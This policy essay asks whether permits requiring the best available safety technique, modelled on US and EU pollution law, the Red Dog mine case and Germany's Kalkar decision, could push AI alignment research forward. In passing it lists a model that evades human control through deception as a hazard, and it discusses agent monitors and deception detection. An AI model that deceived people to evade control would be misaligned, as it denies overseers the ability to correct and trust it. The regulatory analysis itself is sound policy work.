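# Could permits that require the best available safety technique push alignment research forward?

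## What a best-available-technique permit is, and what it would ask of AI developers

A best-available-technique permit allows an applicant to build or run something hazardous, and an authority grants it only if the applicant will use the best available method of controlling the hazard. Such permits are common in pollution law. For example, under the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, a company that wants to build a large cement works in a part of the United States where the air meets national limits must get a permit before it starts construction. The works must have the "best available control technology" for each regulated pollutant it will emit. The company must also show that its emissions will not push the air past the legal limits, and agree to any monitoring needed to check their effect. Anyone with an interest can dispute the choice of control at a public hearing.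 The authority must grant or refuse the permit within a year of receiving the completed application.

Under a similar permit for artificial intelligence (AI), a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models, would be in the same position as the cement works. It could not train or release a new model until it had shown that it was using the best available methods of keeping the model safe. Developers with weaker methods would have to catch up. If the minimum also rose whenever somebody found a better method, the permit might advance alignment research, the work of making AI models pursue what their developers and users intend. It is far from obvious that it would, but regulators have half a century of experience with such permits in pollution control.

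### Rules about methods and rules about harm

Lawyers call this type of requirement a technology-based standard because the limit depends on what a good control method can achieve, regardless of how much harm remains. There are three well-known alternatives. A harm-based limit depends on the damage pollution does. For example, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) caps the concentration of a pollutant in the air at the level that public health requires and leaves the states to decide which sources must cut emissions and by how much. Pollution charges and trading schemes put a price on each ton of pollution and let firms choose how to cut emissions. Congress chose trading for sulphur dioxide in 1990. Under liability, courts make polluters pay for harm after someone has proved it.

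Legislators freely combine the two approaches, and the cement works above faces both a technology-based standard and a harm-based limit. But the choice between them matters. *Uniform and Locally Tailored Emissions Standards in American and European Air Pollution* (Morag-Levine, 2024) describes an example. In 1970 Congress told the EPA to hold toxic air pollutants to levels that left "an ample margin of safety" for public health. Scientists suspected many of these substances of causing cancer even at very low concentrations, and the instruction proved nearly impossible to carry out. In twenty years the EPA listed eight pollutants out of hundreds of candidates. Congress then required large sources of 189 pollutants to cut emissions as far as control technology could achieve, with a health-based check on any remaining risk.

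That history is probably the best argument for trying the approach on AI. Nobody can say with confidence how likely a given model is to cause a catastrophe, or what likelihood the public should accept. It is much easier to check whether a developer has adopted a safeguard that its competitors already use.

The best argument against these permits comes from Edmund Muskie, the senator who did most to bring about the Clean Air Act of 1970. Muskie worried that standards based on feasible controls would leave people unprotected, and thought Congress should decide what health required whether or not industry yet knew how to deliver it. An AI developer could likewise use the best alignment method in existence, receive its permit and still release an unsafe model. The problem may be more serious for AI than for pollution. A scrubber (equipment that washes pollutants out of exhaust gas) that removes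 nine tenths of a pollutant leaves roughly a tenth of the problem, but an alignment method that works in nine cases out of ten may leave most of the danger if the model does something irreversible in the tenth.

### From the Alkali Acts to the Clean Air Act

The idea dates from the Victorian era. Britain's alkali works, which made soda for glass and soap, gave off clouds of acid gas, and in 1874 Parliament amended the Alkali Act of 1863 to require owners to use the "best practicable means" of preventing the discharge. What counted as practicable depended on the neighbourhood. The chief inspector had argued in 1872 that it would be unfair to treat a manufacturer in an empty part of the county like one in a crowded street. Nineteenth-century German regulators instead followed the norm of *Stand der Technik* (roughly, the state of the technology) and aimed to impose the same controls on all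 similar plants, wherever they stood. Morag-Levine traces much of the present difference between American and European law to this disagreement.

In the United States, the Clean Air Act of 1970 relied mainly on harm-based limits, with one large exception. New and modified plants in industries that the EPA listed had to match the best system of emission reduction that the agency judged "adequately demonstrated", after taking cost into account. The exception had a competitive motive as well as an environmental one, because without it firms could have escaped strict controls by building in regions with clean air, and labour unions feared a move to the less unionised South. Amendments in 1977 added the two standards most relevant here, best available control technology (BACT) and lowest achievable emission rate (LAER). The European Union's counterpart, best available techniques (BAT), took its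 present form in *Directive 2010/75/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010).

| Standard | Who sets it | For whom | How much cost counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BACT (United States) | The permitting authority, usually a state agency, case by case | New and modified major plants where the air meets national limits | A good deal: the authority weighs energy, environmental and economic costs |
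| LAER (United States) | The permitting authority, which must follow the strictest limit in any state's plan or the strictest that a similar plant achieves in practice, whichever is tighter | New and modified major plants where the air breaks national limits | Very little: an owner can contest a limit on another state's books by showing that it is unachievable |
| BAT (European Union) | The European Commission, for a whole industry, after an exchange of information with member states, industry and environmental groups; national authorities write the result into permits | New and existing installations in listed industries | Costs enter the definition, and an authority can relax a limit if local or technical conditions make the cost disproportionate to the benefit |

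BACT stands for "best available control technology," but the U.S. Code defines it as an emission limit, based on the "maximum degree of reduction" the permitting authority finds achievable for a given plant. The permit writer works out what the best control would accomplish, now through a five-step procedure that begins with the most stringent option, and the plant has to meet the resulting limit. LAER, the "lowest achievable emission rate," is stricter. Once one plant achieves a rate in practice, the Code's definition makes that rate binding on later plants of the same type in areas with polluted air, with no allowance for expense.

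### What would stand in for the scrubber

An AI permit would cover hazards instead of pollutants. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives examples: a model that enables a non-expert to make a biological or chemical weapon, one that produces highly persuasive disinformation, one with unprecedented hacking ability, or one that evades human control through deception. Developers have several kinds of tools to counter these hazards.

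Alignment techniques shape what a model tries to do. In the most familiar one, people compare pairs of answers and the developer trains the model towards those they prefer. Safeguards against misuse limit what users can get from the model, for example by filtering out requests for help making a nerve agent. Monitoring checks what the model does while it is in use. For example, a second model might read every command an AI agent issues and alert a person to suspicious ones. Evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a mock company network.

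An evaluation is more like the gauge on a chimney than the scrubber inside it, because it measures a hazard but does not control it by itself. Air permits depend on gauges too, and an applicant normally has to supply a year of continuous air measurements before the hearing. Those measurements are in tons and micrograms, so the permit writer can rank controls on a common scale. AI has no agreed unit of misalignment, so an AI permit might have to prescribe procedures where an air permit sets a number. Better evaluations would be part of the research that the permit should encourage.

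### Three ways to push research forward

"Pushing research forward" can mean different things, and a permit could bring about one of them without the others.

Diffusion is the spread of existing methods. West Germany imposed strict limits on power plant emissions in 1983 to get operators to install two known technologies, one that removes sulphur from flue gas and one that uses catalysts to reduce nitrogen oxides. The AI equivalent would be a developer without an agent monitor adopting the kind its rivals run. Improvement means making an existing method better or cheaper, for example so that the monitor catches more bad commands or raises fewer false alarms. Invention is the creation of a new method, such as a reliable way to read a model's goals from its internal workings.

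A rule that demands what is available will, almost by definition, spread existing technology. It produces improvement only if somebody has a reason to do better than the current minimum, and firms may have reasons not to. Invention is harder still to bring about, because an authority cannot order an applicant to install something that does not exist. The 1970 standard for new plants was even more cautious. Morag-Levine points out that an available technology could still fall short because nobody had adequately demonstrated it. Lawmakers can instead set a requirement that no existing method meets and leave industry to find one, a strategy known as technology-forcing, but they then give up the permit's main attraction, which is that compliance is known to be possible. Congress did hope to do more than spread existing technology. For nitrogen oxides and several other pollutants, the U.S. Code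 directs the EPA to write rules that include "a framework for stimulating improved control technology".

The distinction also helps in assessing claims about AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which disputes the view that regulation makes a country lose its lead in AI, argues that mandatory benchmarks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) would give alignment research more structure. That could plausibly lead to improvement, since people who must run the same tests repeatedly tend to get better at them. But the paper also argues that the field lacks fundamental theories of alignment, and that tinkering cannot replace them. If so, the field needs an invention, and requiring developers to run today's tests would not obviously help produce it.

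### Where the idea appears in AI policy

The closest thing to a best-available-technique rule in the early literature comes from a paper by Anderljung and colleagues, 24 authors from universities, research institutes and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They proposed a first set of safety standards built around risk assessment and outside scrutiny, and added that frontier models would probably warrant stricter standards in time. One of their examples of a stricter standard was "adopting state-of-the-art alignment techniques", though they described such practices as nascent and in need of further development. The paper also discusses licences for releasing frontier models, and perhaps for developing them, but it does not make a licence conditional on using the best technique.

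Their main proposal is closer to the Victorian inspector's approach than to the German norm. A developer would assess each model's risks, and the result would determine which safeguards, if any, the model needed. A rule requiring every frontier developer to use state-of-the-art alignment techniques would apply even to models that no one had shown to be dangerous. Such a rule looks more attractive if dangerous capabilities can appear unpredictably and escape detection, as the same authors argue.

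Later work developed the idea of a licence much further than the idea of a required technique. *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a form of approval regulation, under which a firm may not market a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. The scheme draws on the US systems for certifying aircraft and drugs. Developers would need authorisation before training any AI model above a high compute threshold. During training, the regulator would specify requirements for release and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. After training, the regulator would check the results.

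An approval of this kind requires evidence that the product is safe, while a best-available-technique permit requires evidence that the applicant used the best available control. Approval gives more assurance, but only if someone can design experiments to test for safety. *Certified Safe* lists designing reliable experiments and compiling a complete set of requirements to test among the major obstacles, and includes better evaluation techniques in its urgent recommendations. A technique permit could start sooner because it only requires comparing methods, though that still takes enough measurement to tell a better method from a worse one.

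*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes an approach in which the developer has to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. It argues that where best practices are not yet well established, it is more efficient to let the few companies concerned identify adequate ones, and especially important to give them an incentive to innovate. This is a serious objection to the permit, because a regulator who names the best technique too early may choose a poor one.

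Political support for licensing has weakened since these proposals began. OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, but *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the US federal government has since opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI. Some proposals still include a rising minimum standard. Under a 2026 blueprint from the advocacy group ARI, for example, federal standards would "never fall below a level already set".

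None of these works draws on pollution permits. Writers who look to history for guidance on AI tend to choose other cases, such as the industrial-era laws that *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) refers to in its title. The closest work is *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, a legal analysis of what makes a control "appropriate" and "state of the art" under the European Union's AI law. It borrows safety regulation's test that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, which clearly resembles the best practicable means of the Alkali Acts. Nobody seems to have explicitly applied BACT or BAT to frontier developers and worked out in detail what it would require of them.

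## How a permit writer picks the required control

The core of the BACT definition in the U.S. Code is a single long sentence, and its phrases pull in different directions.

The permit writer looks for the "maximum" reduction the plant could make, but must also weigh costs and other impacts, and so can set a looser limit if cutting the last few tons would be too expensive or cause some other problem. The authority decides "on a case-by-case basis", considering each plant's own fuel and site. The plant can achieve the reduction through cleaner fuels and process changes, as well as equipment added to the chimney, provided the methods are "available", a term whose meaning lawyers have disputed.

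BACT can never be looser than the uniform national standards that the EPA sets for new plants in many industries. In its guidance, the EPA (2015) gives two reasons for not relying on those standards alone. A national standard has to be one that every new plant in an industry can reasonably meet, although some could do better, and the agency lacks the staff to revise its standards as fast as technology improves. With case-by-case review, a better control can spread as soon as the next applicant comes along. This is the agency's argument for its own programme and not a measurement, but it suggests that a permit of this kind could spread a new method without anyone having to rewrite a rule.

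### Starting from the top

The definition leaves open where the permit writer should begin. An authority could start with an ordinary control and ask whether anything better was worth the money, or start with the strictest control and ask whether there was a good reason to relax it. An EPA official chose the second approach in a December 1987 memorandum, and the EPA (1990) set out the resulting "top-down" procedure in a draft handbook, the *New Source Review Workshop Manual*. Industry disliked both the policy and how it was adopted. INGAA's *Options for Addressing EPA’s Best Available Control Technology Top-Down Policy*, a study for gas-pipeline companies, objected that the EPA had adopted the policy internally without inviting public comment.

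In the first of the five steps, the applicant lists every control with a practical potential for use on the plant. The list has to include controls used abroad, controls used on similar exhaust gases in other industries, cleaner processes, and combinations of these. It also includes any control that an authority has required under the stricter LAER standard, and such controls usually rank at the top. Applicants look for candidates in an EPA database of past permits, in trade journals and among equipment vendors. The EPA has not historically made applicants build a different kind of plant. For example, a company that wants to burn coal doesn't have to consider a gas turbine, even though gas is cleaner, unless the state asks it to.

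Next, the applicant removes technically infeasible controls from the list. To remove one, it must show on physical, chemical or engineering grounds that the control would not work at the plant. If spending more money would solve the problem, the control stays on the list and its cost is considered later. The permit writer usually presumes that a control works if another authority has already required it in a permit.

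In the third step, the permit writer ranks the remaining controls by effectiveness, using a common unit such as pounds of dust per ton of cement. The permit writer must also decide how well each control will perform, since the same type of scrubber might remove 90% of a pollutant in one plant and 98% in another. The presumption is that the applicant can match the best result at similar plants unless it explains why it cannot. A scrubber that is too expensive to run at 98% may still stay on the list at 90 or 95%.

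The fourth step is to weigh the impacts, starting with the top-ranked control. An applicant that accepts this control still checks for harmful side effects but usually doesn't have to supply cost figures for the alternatives. An applicant that wants a weaker control must explain on the public record why the top one is inappropriate, then do the same for each control down the ranking until it reaches one it cannot rule out.

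Energy impacts are mostly the fuel or electricity that a control uses, and the applicant can usually count them as part of its cost. Environmental impacts are side effects such as dirty water from a scrubber. They rarely determine which control is chosen, but they did in an example the EPA gives of a municipal waste incinerator. A wet scrubber could have removed up to 95% of the sulphur dioxide, but the authority chose a combination of equipment that removed about 83% because it also caught nearly all the dust and most of the acid gases, along with metals and dioxins.

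The permit writer judges cost by comparison, asking what the control would cost per ton of pollutant removed and whether similar plants have already paid about that much. Whether the firm can afford it generally doesn't matter, because the EPA treats BACT as part of the ordinary cost of doing business. An applicant has a stronger case if it can show that its site is unusual. A plant in a desert, for example, might have to bring in water for a scrubber from far away.

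In the last step, the most effective control not yet eliminated becomes BACT. The permit writer turns it into an emission limit, specifies how the plant will demonstrate compliance, and releases the draft permit for public comment. Until it issues the final permit, the authority can consider new information, including permits that other authorities have granted in the meantime, so the requirement can tighten while an application is pending.

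The most important feature of the procedure is that if the applicant fails to make its case against a control, the choice should "default to the highest level of control" that the applicant has not eliminated. An authority that cannot tell whether the applicant's objections are sound should therefore require the stricter control. This default seems right because the applicant knows more about its own plant than anyone else. Under the opposite default, it could get a weaker limit by withholding information.

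### Two measures of cost

Permit writers express cost in dollars per ton of pollutant removed, and they calculate it in two ways. Average cost-effectiveness compares a control with having no control at all:

> Average cost per ton = annual cost of the control ÷ (annual emissions without control − annual emissions with the control)

The annual cost includes operating expenses and a yearly share of the purchase price. Emissions "without control" are a realistic upper bound on what the plant would emit with no equipment to reduce them.

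Incremental cost-effectiveness compares a control with the next most stringent one:

> Incremental cost per ton = (annual cost of the control − annual cost of the next control) ÷ (annual emissions with the next control − annual emissions with the control)

The incremental figure shows what the last few tons cost. It is often much higher than the average, so applicants like to cite it. The EPA Environmental Appeals Board's *Inter-Power of New York, Inc* (1994) recounts that an EPA regional office decided against requiring a New York power project to burn coal averaging less than 1.87% sulphur, partly because the incremental cost would be a significant economic penalty. Its other reason was that the limit it proposed was already the lowest for any such plant in the Northeast, apart from one with a unique source of coal.

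The EPA warns against relying too heavily on the incremental figure, which can make a control look unreasonable when its average cost is normal. The figure also depends on which alternatives the applicant includes. The EPA wants applicants to leave out any option that costs more and removes less than another, because comparisons with it mean little. Cost estimates are typically accurate only to within 20 or 30%, so permit writers should treat controls whose costs differ by less than that as equally expensive.

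### A gas turbine, worked through

In the manual's invented example, a utility wants to install a 75-megawatt gas turbine to meet peak demand and agrees to a binding cap of 1,000 operating hours a year. Without controls, the turbine would emit 282 tons of nitrogen oxides a year.

Injecting water or steam into the turbine reduces the formation of nitrogen oxides. Selective catalytic reduction (SCR) converts those that still form into nitrogen and water by adding ammonia to the exhaust and passing the mixture over a catalyst. A related method works without a catalyst but needs exhaust at 1,300 to 2,100°F. The turbine's exhaust is at about 1,000°F, so the applicant rules it out.

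The exhaust is too hot for SCR, and nobody has used SCR on this type of turbine. It stays on the list because the operator could cool the exhaust by mixing in air, though that would raise the cost and make the catalyst less effective. After talking to vendors, the applicant assumes that SCR would remove 50% of the nitrogen oxides left after steam injection, although some plants report 90%. At 50%, SCR would lower the concentration from 25 parts per million (ppm) with steam injection alone to 13 ppm.

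| Control | Tons emitted per year | Tons removed per year | Annual cost | Average cost per ton | Incremental cost per ton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam injection plus SCR (13 ppm) | 22 | 260 | $1,717,000 | $6,600 | $56,200 |
| Steam injection (25 ppm) | 42 | 240 | $593,000 | $2,470 | $8,460 |
| Water injection (42 ppm) | 70 | 212 | $356,000 | $1,680 | $800 |
| Steam injection, national minimum (93 ppm) | 156 | 126 | $288,000 | $2,285 | none |

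The applicant has to start with the top row. Dividing $1,717,000 by 260 tons gives an average of about $6,600 a ton. Compared with steam injection alone, SCR removes another 20 tons for an extra $1,124,000 a year, or $56,200 a ton. The applicant argues that $6,600 is far more than similar plants have recently paid. The turbines that use SCR run much longer hours and have equipment that already cools the exhaust. While removing the extra 20 tons of nitrogen oxides, SCR could also release up to 20 tons a year of ammonia, which is toxic. The authority agrees, rejects SCR and sets the limit at 25 ppm.

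The authority seems to have given incremental cost less weight than one might expect. Steam injection costs $8,460 for each ton it removes beyond what water injection would, more than the $6,600 average cost per ton that counted against SCR. The authority still requires steam injection because other authorities have recently required it at similar plants.

In a second version of the example, the utility installs two turbines that run for 5,000 hours a year and recover heat from their exhaust. SCR works better here, getting down to 9 ppm. It costs roughly $11 million per turbine in both versions, but now removes 1,335 tons a year instead of 260. The average cost falls to $2,531 a ton, and the EPA sees no persuasive case for rejecting SCR, although the incremental cost is still $12,200. Whether a plant must install SCR therefore depends largely on how many hours it runs. The permit has to make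 those hours a binding condition, because an applicant could otherwise promise short hours and then run the turbine all year.

The required control also depends on location and date. If the first turbine stood beside a national park or a city with dirty air, a cost of $6,600 a ton might not be high enough to rule out SCR. In a third version of the example, the turbines burn oil, and the applicant rules out SCR because sulphur in the fuel would ruin the catalyst. The EPA added a footnote explaining that better catalysts had since overcome this problem. The 93 ppm floor is also out of date, because the EPA published new turbine standards in January 2026. According to Headwaters Wire's *EPA denies one petition, partially denies another on turbine emission standards* (2026), the new standards remain in effect after the agency rejected most of the objections to them.

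### When nobody can measure the emissions

The turbine example assumes that emissions from the exhaust can be measured. Where measurement is impossible or too expensive, the EPA's regulations, though not the statute, let the authority require a particular design, piece of equipment or way of working (a "work-practice standard") instead of a numerical limit. For instance, vapour that leaks from valves on outdoor storage tanks is hard to capture and measure, so a permit might require the operator to inspect the valves regularly and repair any leaks.

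When it uses this exception, the authority must state, as far as possible, how much the required practice should reduce emissions. It must also let the plant comply by other means that achieve equivalent results.

An AI permit would probably have to rely on this exception much of the time. The second condition would then be especially important for research, because it lets a developer use a new method in place of the prescribed one. But the developer would have to show that the new method was at least as good, which requires a way to measure both. Where measurement is poor, the exception may keep the established method in place even when a better one exists.

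### The Red Dog mine

A default in favour of the strictest control works only if the authority applies it, and state authorities may have reasons to be lenient. The U.S. Supreme Court dealt with this problem in *Alaska Department of Environmental Conservation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004).

The Red Dog zinc mine in Alaska, about 100 miles north of the Arctic Circle, was the largest private employer in its region and supplied a quarter of the area's wages. In 1996 its operator, Cominco, began a project with state funding to raise output by 40%, which required more electricity from diesel generators. In March 1999 Alaska's environmental department provisionally chose selective catalytic reduction (SCR) for one of the generators because it would remove 90% of the nitrogen oxides. Cominco then added a new generator to its application and proposed Low NOx, an engine modification that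 would remove 30% by improving the mixing of air and fuel.

Alaska used the top-down procedure, although the Court noted that no statute or regulation requires it. The state ranked SCR first and found it technically and economically feasible. Cominco had estimated the cost at $5,643 per ton. The state said this was too high and used Cominco's own data to calculate a cost of $1,586 to $2,279 per ton, which it considered well within the normal range. Under the procedure, the state should then have required SCR.

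Instead, in May 1999, the state proposed to accept Low NOx. Cominco had offered to fit it to all seven generators, including the old ones, and calculated that this would cut emissions by 396 tons a year more than putting SCR on two. This assumed that some generators would be idle at any given time. If all seven ran continuously, emissions would be 79 tons higher than with SCR. The National Park Service objected, and the EPA agreed that a state could not excuse a new generator from BACT in return for improvements to old ones outside the BACT review.

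According to Gombos (2019), in *Alaska Dep't of Envtl. Conservation v. E.P.A.*, the EPA did not dispute that Low NOx on all seven generators would produce lower emissions overall. Supporters of BACT should be troubled that a rule demanding the best control on each new machine can evidently rule out a cheaper set of controls that reduces emissions more. But by the time of the final permit, Cominco had already agreed to fit Low NOx to four of the old generators for other reasons, and the Court found no evidence that fitting it to the remaining three would reduce emissions more than SCR on the new one alone.

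Alaska dropped that argument and turned to cost. In September 1999 it declared the cost of SCR disproportionate, comparing the mine to a rural electric utility that would have to raise its prices by 20%. It admitted that it lacked the data to judge the effect on the mine's profits or competitiveness. The EPA suggested analyzing how SCR would affect Cominco specifically, even though it usually considers a firm's finances irrelevant. Cominco declined to provide the figures, citing confidentiality. In December the state issued a final permit with Low NOx for the new generator, to support the project "and its contributions to the region". The EPA responded with orders that blocked construction.

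The Court upheld the EPA by five votes to four. Justice Ginsburg wrote for the majority that the words "maximum" and "achievable" limit a state's discretion, and that the EPA may stop construction when a state's choice of BACT is unreasonable. Alaska's choice was unreasonable because the state admitted that it had no basis for judging the effect on the mine, yet cited that effect as its reason. The majority also accepted the EPA's argument for federal oversight. Congress had feared that companies would play states off against one another by threatening to build wherever the rules were weakest.

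Justice Kennedy, writing for the four dissenters, replied that the statute lets the permitting authority "determine" BACT, which means deciding it conclusively. In his view, Alaska had weighed the factors that Congress listed, and if the EPA thought the result irrational, it should have challenged the permit in state court like anyone else. Kennedy also worried about delay, because a single federal official could now undo a permit after a process that can cost applicants up to $500,000 and, for complex projects, take five to seven years. The EPA conceded that most states did the job properly.

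The state chooses the control. The EPA can block an unreasonable choice but cannot substitute its own, and in court it must prove that the state's choice was unreasonable. The majority left Alaska free to choose Low NOx again if it could justify the choice better. But Alaska had meanwhile issued a permit that required SCR unless the state won its case. Alaska lost, so the mine had to use SCR. Such interventions are rare. By the EPA's count, only two other reported court decisions had involved orders of this kind. The strictness of BACT therefore depends mostly on state agencies and how hard they press applicants for the facts.

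## What counts as available in environmental and nuclear law

Regulators using the top-down procedure can choose only among the controls on its list, so the outcome depends heavily on which methods are listed. An AI permit would have the same problem. Suppose a university group publishes a way to detect deception in small models, and no company has tried it on a large one. It may be the best method anyone has, but it isn't clear that a regulator could call it available.

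Environmental and nuclear law use several tests for whether a technique counts as available. The table orders them by how far each lets an authority go beyond methods in ordinary use, from least to most demanding for applicants. The order is rough, and the American "adequately demonstrated" test and the European definition are close enough that they could be swapped.

| Test | What an authority can require | Who has to prove what |
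|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated in practice (BACT) | A method that a similar plant already runs | The applicant must look for such methods and show why any it rejects would not work |
| Transfer from another industry | A method that works on similar exhaust or in a similar process elsewhere | In a permit, the applicant must show why the method would not carry over; in a national rule, the EPA must show why it would |
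| Achieved in practice (LAER) | The lowest emission rate that a similar plant really achieves, with little regard to cost | The agency checks the rate; the applicant must show special technical circumstances |
| Adequately demonstrated (US standards for new plants) | A limit that plants do not yet meet routinely, if the evidence supports a projection | The EPA must publish its data and defend the projection in court |
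| Available techniques (European Union) | A technique developed far enough for the industry to adopt on viable terms | The European Commission, using data from industry and member states |
| State of science and technology (German nuclear law) | Every precaution that science considers necessary, whether or not anyone can build it | The applicant must satisfy the licensing authority |

### Methods that somebody already runs

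The EPA worked out what "available" means for BACT in a series of permit appeals, which *A Critical Review of the Environmental Protection Agency's Standards* (Wilson, Martin and Friedland, 1990) examined soon afterwards. In one, the applicant for a planned waste incinerator in Pennsauken, New Jersey, did not want to install thermal de-NOx, which reduces nitrogen oxides by injecting ammonia into hot exhaust. The EPA's Administrator treated availability as a practical question of "whether the technology can be put into use". A nearly identical incinerator was already running with thermal de-NOx, so the applicant had to show that the technique would not work at Pennsauken, and had not done so.

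In a later appeal, two environmental groups argued that an incinerator in Spokane, Washington, should have to recycle and sort waste before burning it. Sorting waste was not new, but the Administrator ruled that the groups had not shown it to be an available control. There were no studies or operating data on how sorting would affect emissions when combined with conventional equipment. Wilson and colleagues read the decision to mean that a method counts as available only if its effect on emissions can be quantified and there are enough data to estimate its costs and side effects.

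That condition could be a bigger obstacle for AI than the requirement of prior use. Developers already use many alignment techniques, but nobody can say how much any of them reduces the chance of a catastrophe. A strict reading of the Spokane ruling would therefore exclude most alignment techniques.

The EPA later tried to write a precise definition in *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) and Nonattainment New Source Review (NSR)* (1996), a proposal to overhaul the permit rules. A method would be "demonstrated in practice" if certain existing rules or permits required it, or if a plant had run it continually for at least six months at half or more of the plant's design capacity and a test near full load had confirmed its performance. Equipment running abroad could qualify in the same way. The agency chose six months because its rules already allowed that long for breaking in replacement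 equipment, so the figure is little guide to how long a new control takes to fail.

### Methods from another industry

A method used for years elsewhere may still be new to the applicant's industry. The top-down list includes controls used on similar exhaust elsewhere, but the *BACT Guidelines* (2016) from SCAQMD, the air regulator for the Los Angeles area, also distinguish between equipment that cleans exhaust and changes to the production process. The equipment can transfer between industries with similar exhaust streams, while process changes can transfer only between industries with similar processes.

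The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears most challenges to national air rules, accepted a transfer of this kind in *Lignite Energy Council v. EPA* (1999). The EPA had based a limit for industrial boilers on the performance of selective catalytic reduction at power plants. The court held that the agency could make up for a shortage of data by extrapolating reasonably from another industry, but not by speculating.

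With AI, the usual question would be whether a method that works on one model also works on a larger or differently trained one. Engineers can compare two exhaust streams by measuring their temperature and chemical content, but it is much less clear which properties two models must share for a result from one to be good evidence about the other.

### The lowest rate achieved in practice

The lowest achievable emission rate (LAER) is known as the strictest American standard, and its treatment of cost justifies that reputation. If a comparable facility already uses a control, the South Coast Air Quality Management District (SCAQMD) takes that as evidence that the industry can afford it. An applicant can still ask for an exception on technical grounds, for example if its site has no natural gas.

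But LAER sets a cautious standard of evidence. SCAQMD accepts a limit from another agency's permit only after checking that the plant is meeting it. If no permit or guideline contains the method, at least one vendor must offer it for full-scale use in the United States, with a performance warranty, parts and service. The method must also have run reliably for six months, and a test or other data must show that it works across the equipment's normal operating range. The guidelines do let the agency go further and require any method that is technologically feasible and cost-effective, but it rarely does so, partly because state law prescribes a procedure that may run past the deadline for deciding the permit.

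California's Supreme Court allowed the same agency more freedom in writing a general rule. In *American Coatings Association v. South Coast Air Quality Management District* (2012), paint manufacturers challenged limits on the solvents in their products, which the agency had set under a state standard called "best available retrofit control technology". The court held that "available" could include technology that did not yet exist, provided the agency reasonably expected it to exist by the compliance deadline. A rule that takes effect in several years leaves time to develop the technology, unlike a permit for a plant that a company wants to start building next month.

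### Adequately demonstrated

The "adequately demonstrated" test for new plants sounds more cautious than "available", but the D.C. Circuit has let the EPA look some way ahead.

In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), cement makers challenged a limit on dust from their kilns. The court ruled that the EPA could look beyond the current state of the art and project what new plants would be able to do, as long as it based the projection on existing technology and not on a "crystal ball" inquiry. The court still sent the standard back, because the EPA had released details of its tests only after issuing the standard and had not answered the industry's criticisms of them. It upheld the standard in 1975, after the agency addressed these problems.

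*Essex Chemical Corp. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), on sulphuric acid plants and coal-fired boilers, supplied the usual definition of an adequately demonstrated system. Such a system is "reasonably reliable, reasonably efficient", and not exorbitantly expensive or harmful to the environment. The court said that plants need not already meet the limit routinely, but the limit could not be purely theoretical or experimental. It also sent parts of the standards back to the EPA, partly because they made no allowance for start-up, shutdown and breakdowns.

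*Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981) went furthest in letting a regulator rely on future improvements. The EPA had ordered new coal-fired power plants to remove up to 90% of their sulphur dioxide, and utilities objected that existing scrubbers had not sustained that level. The court upheld the standard, holding that the agency could assume improvements in design and operation if substantial evidence showed that they were feasible and would deliver the required performance.

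The Sierra Club wanted every plant to achieve 90% removal. The EPA had allowed plants burning low-sulphur coal to remove as little as 70%, in part so that they could use dry scrubbing, a cheaper method not yet proven at full scale. A uniform 90% rule would have favoured the established wet scrubbers and might have ended work on dry scrubbing. The court also accepted this reasoning. The EPA therefore used the same standard to push one technology beyond its demonstrated performance while sparing another a limit it could not yet meet.

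This test looks more promising for AI research than BACT's, because the regulator can require somewhat more than anyone has achieved. But the regulator must justify its projections with evidence. The judges in these decisions could examine test results from real kilns and scrubbers, and an AI regulator would need comparable data.

### The European definition

The European Union's industrial emissions directive calls techniques available if they are "developed on a scale which allows implementation in the relevant industrial sector". Implementation must be economically and technically viable, taking account of costs and advantages. The techniques need not be in use in the member state concerned, as long as the operator can reasonably access them.

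As worded, this definition doesn't require any plant to be using the technique. A pilot project could be enough if it showed that the industry could adopt the method. But the directive has a separate category of "emerging" techniques, which would bring benefits "if commercially developed", and these do not set the limits in permits. In practice the Commission also relies heavily on data from working plants, so its conclusions are probably more cautious than the wording requires.

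European courts have said less about availability than American courts. Poland challenged the Commission's 2017 conclusions for large combustion plants, arguing among other things that the new emission levels were disproportionate. The EU's General Court annulled the conclusions in 2021 because the Commission had adopted them under the wrong voting rules. The court did not decide whether the techniques justified the limits. The Commission readopted the conclusions later that year.

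### The Kalkar decision

German law distinguishes three levels of technical requirement. The Federal Constitutional Court set them out on 8 August 1978 in a case about a fast breeder reactor near Kalkar. Fast breeders produce more fissile fuel than they consume. A farmer who lived nearby had challenged the construction licence, and the court had to decide whether the Atomic Energy Act was too vague to authorise such a reactor.

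The lowest level is the "generally accepted rules of technology". An authority only has to find out what most practitioners think, which is easy, but the rules always lag behind new developments. The next level up is the "state of the art" (*Stand der Technik*), a phrase that the EU's AI Act also uses. Here the authority looks to the forefront of technical development. A method no longer needs general acceptance or a long record, so officials have to work through the experts' disagreements and decide for themselves what is necessary and feasible.

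The Atomic Energy Act uses the highest level, the "state of science and technology". A licence requires every precaution against damage that is necessary according to the latest science. If engineers cannot yet build one of those precautions, the authority must refuse the licence, because the court wrote that present technical feasibility does not limit which precautions are necessary.

This is a different kind of requirement from "best available". There is always a best available method, even if all the methods are poor, and an applicant that adopts it has met the requirement. Under the Kalkar rule, an applicant may only be able to wait for the missing invention or pay for its development. The rule is a judgement about harm, expressed in technical language, and it addresses Senator Muskie's objection to standards based on feasible controls.

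The court upheld the Act. It did not demand absolute safety, which it said would rule out almost any use of technology. Once the authority had excluded damage by the standards of practical reason, citizens had to accept the remaining risk. German authorities licensed three large reactors of a standard design in 1982. Builders finished the Kalkar reactor in 1985, but the state government withheld permission to operate it, and the federal government abandoned the project in 1991.

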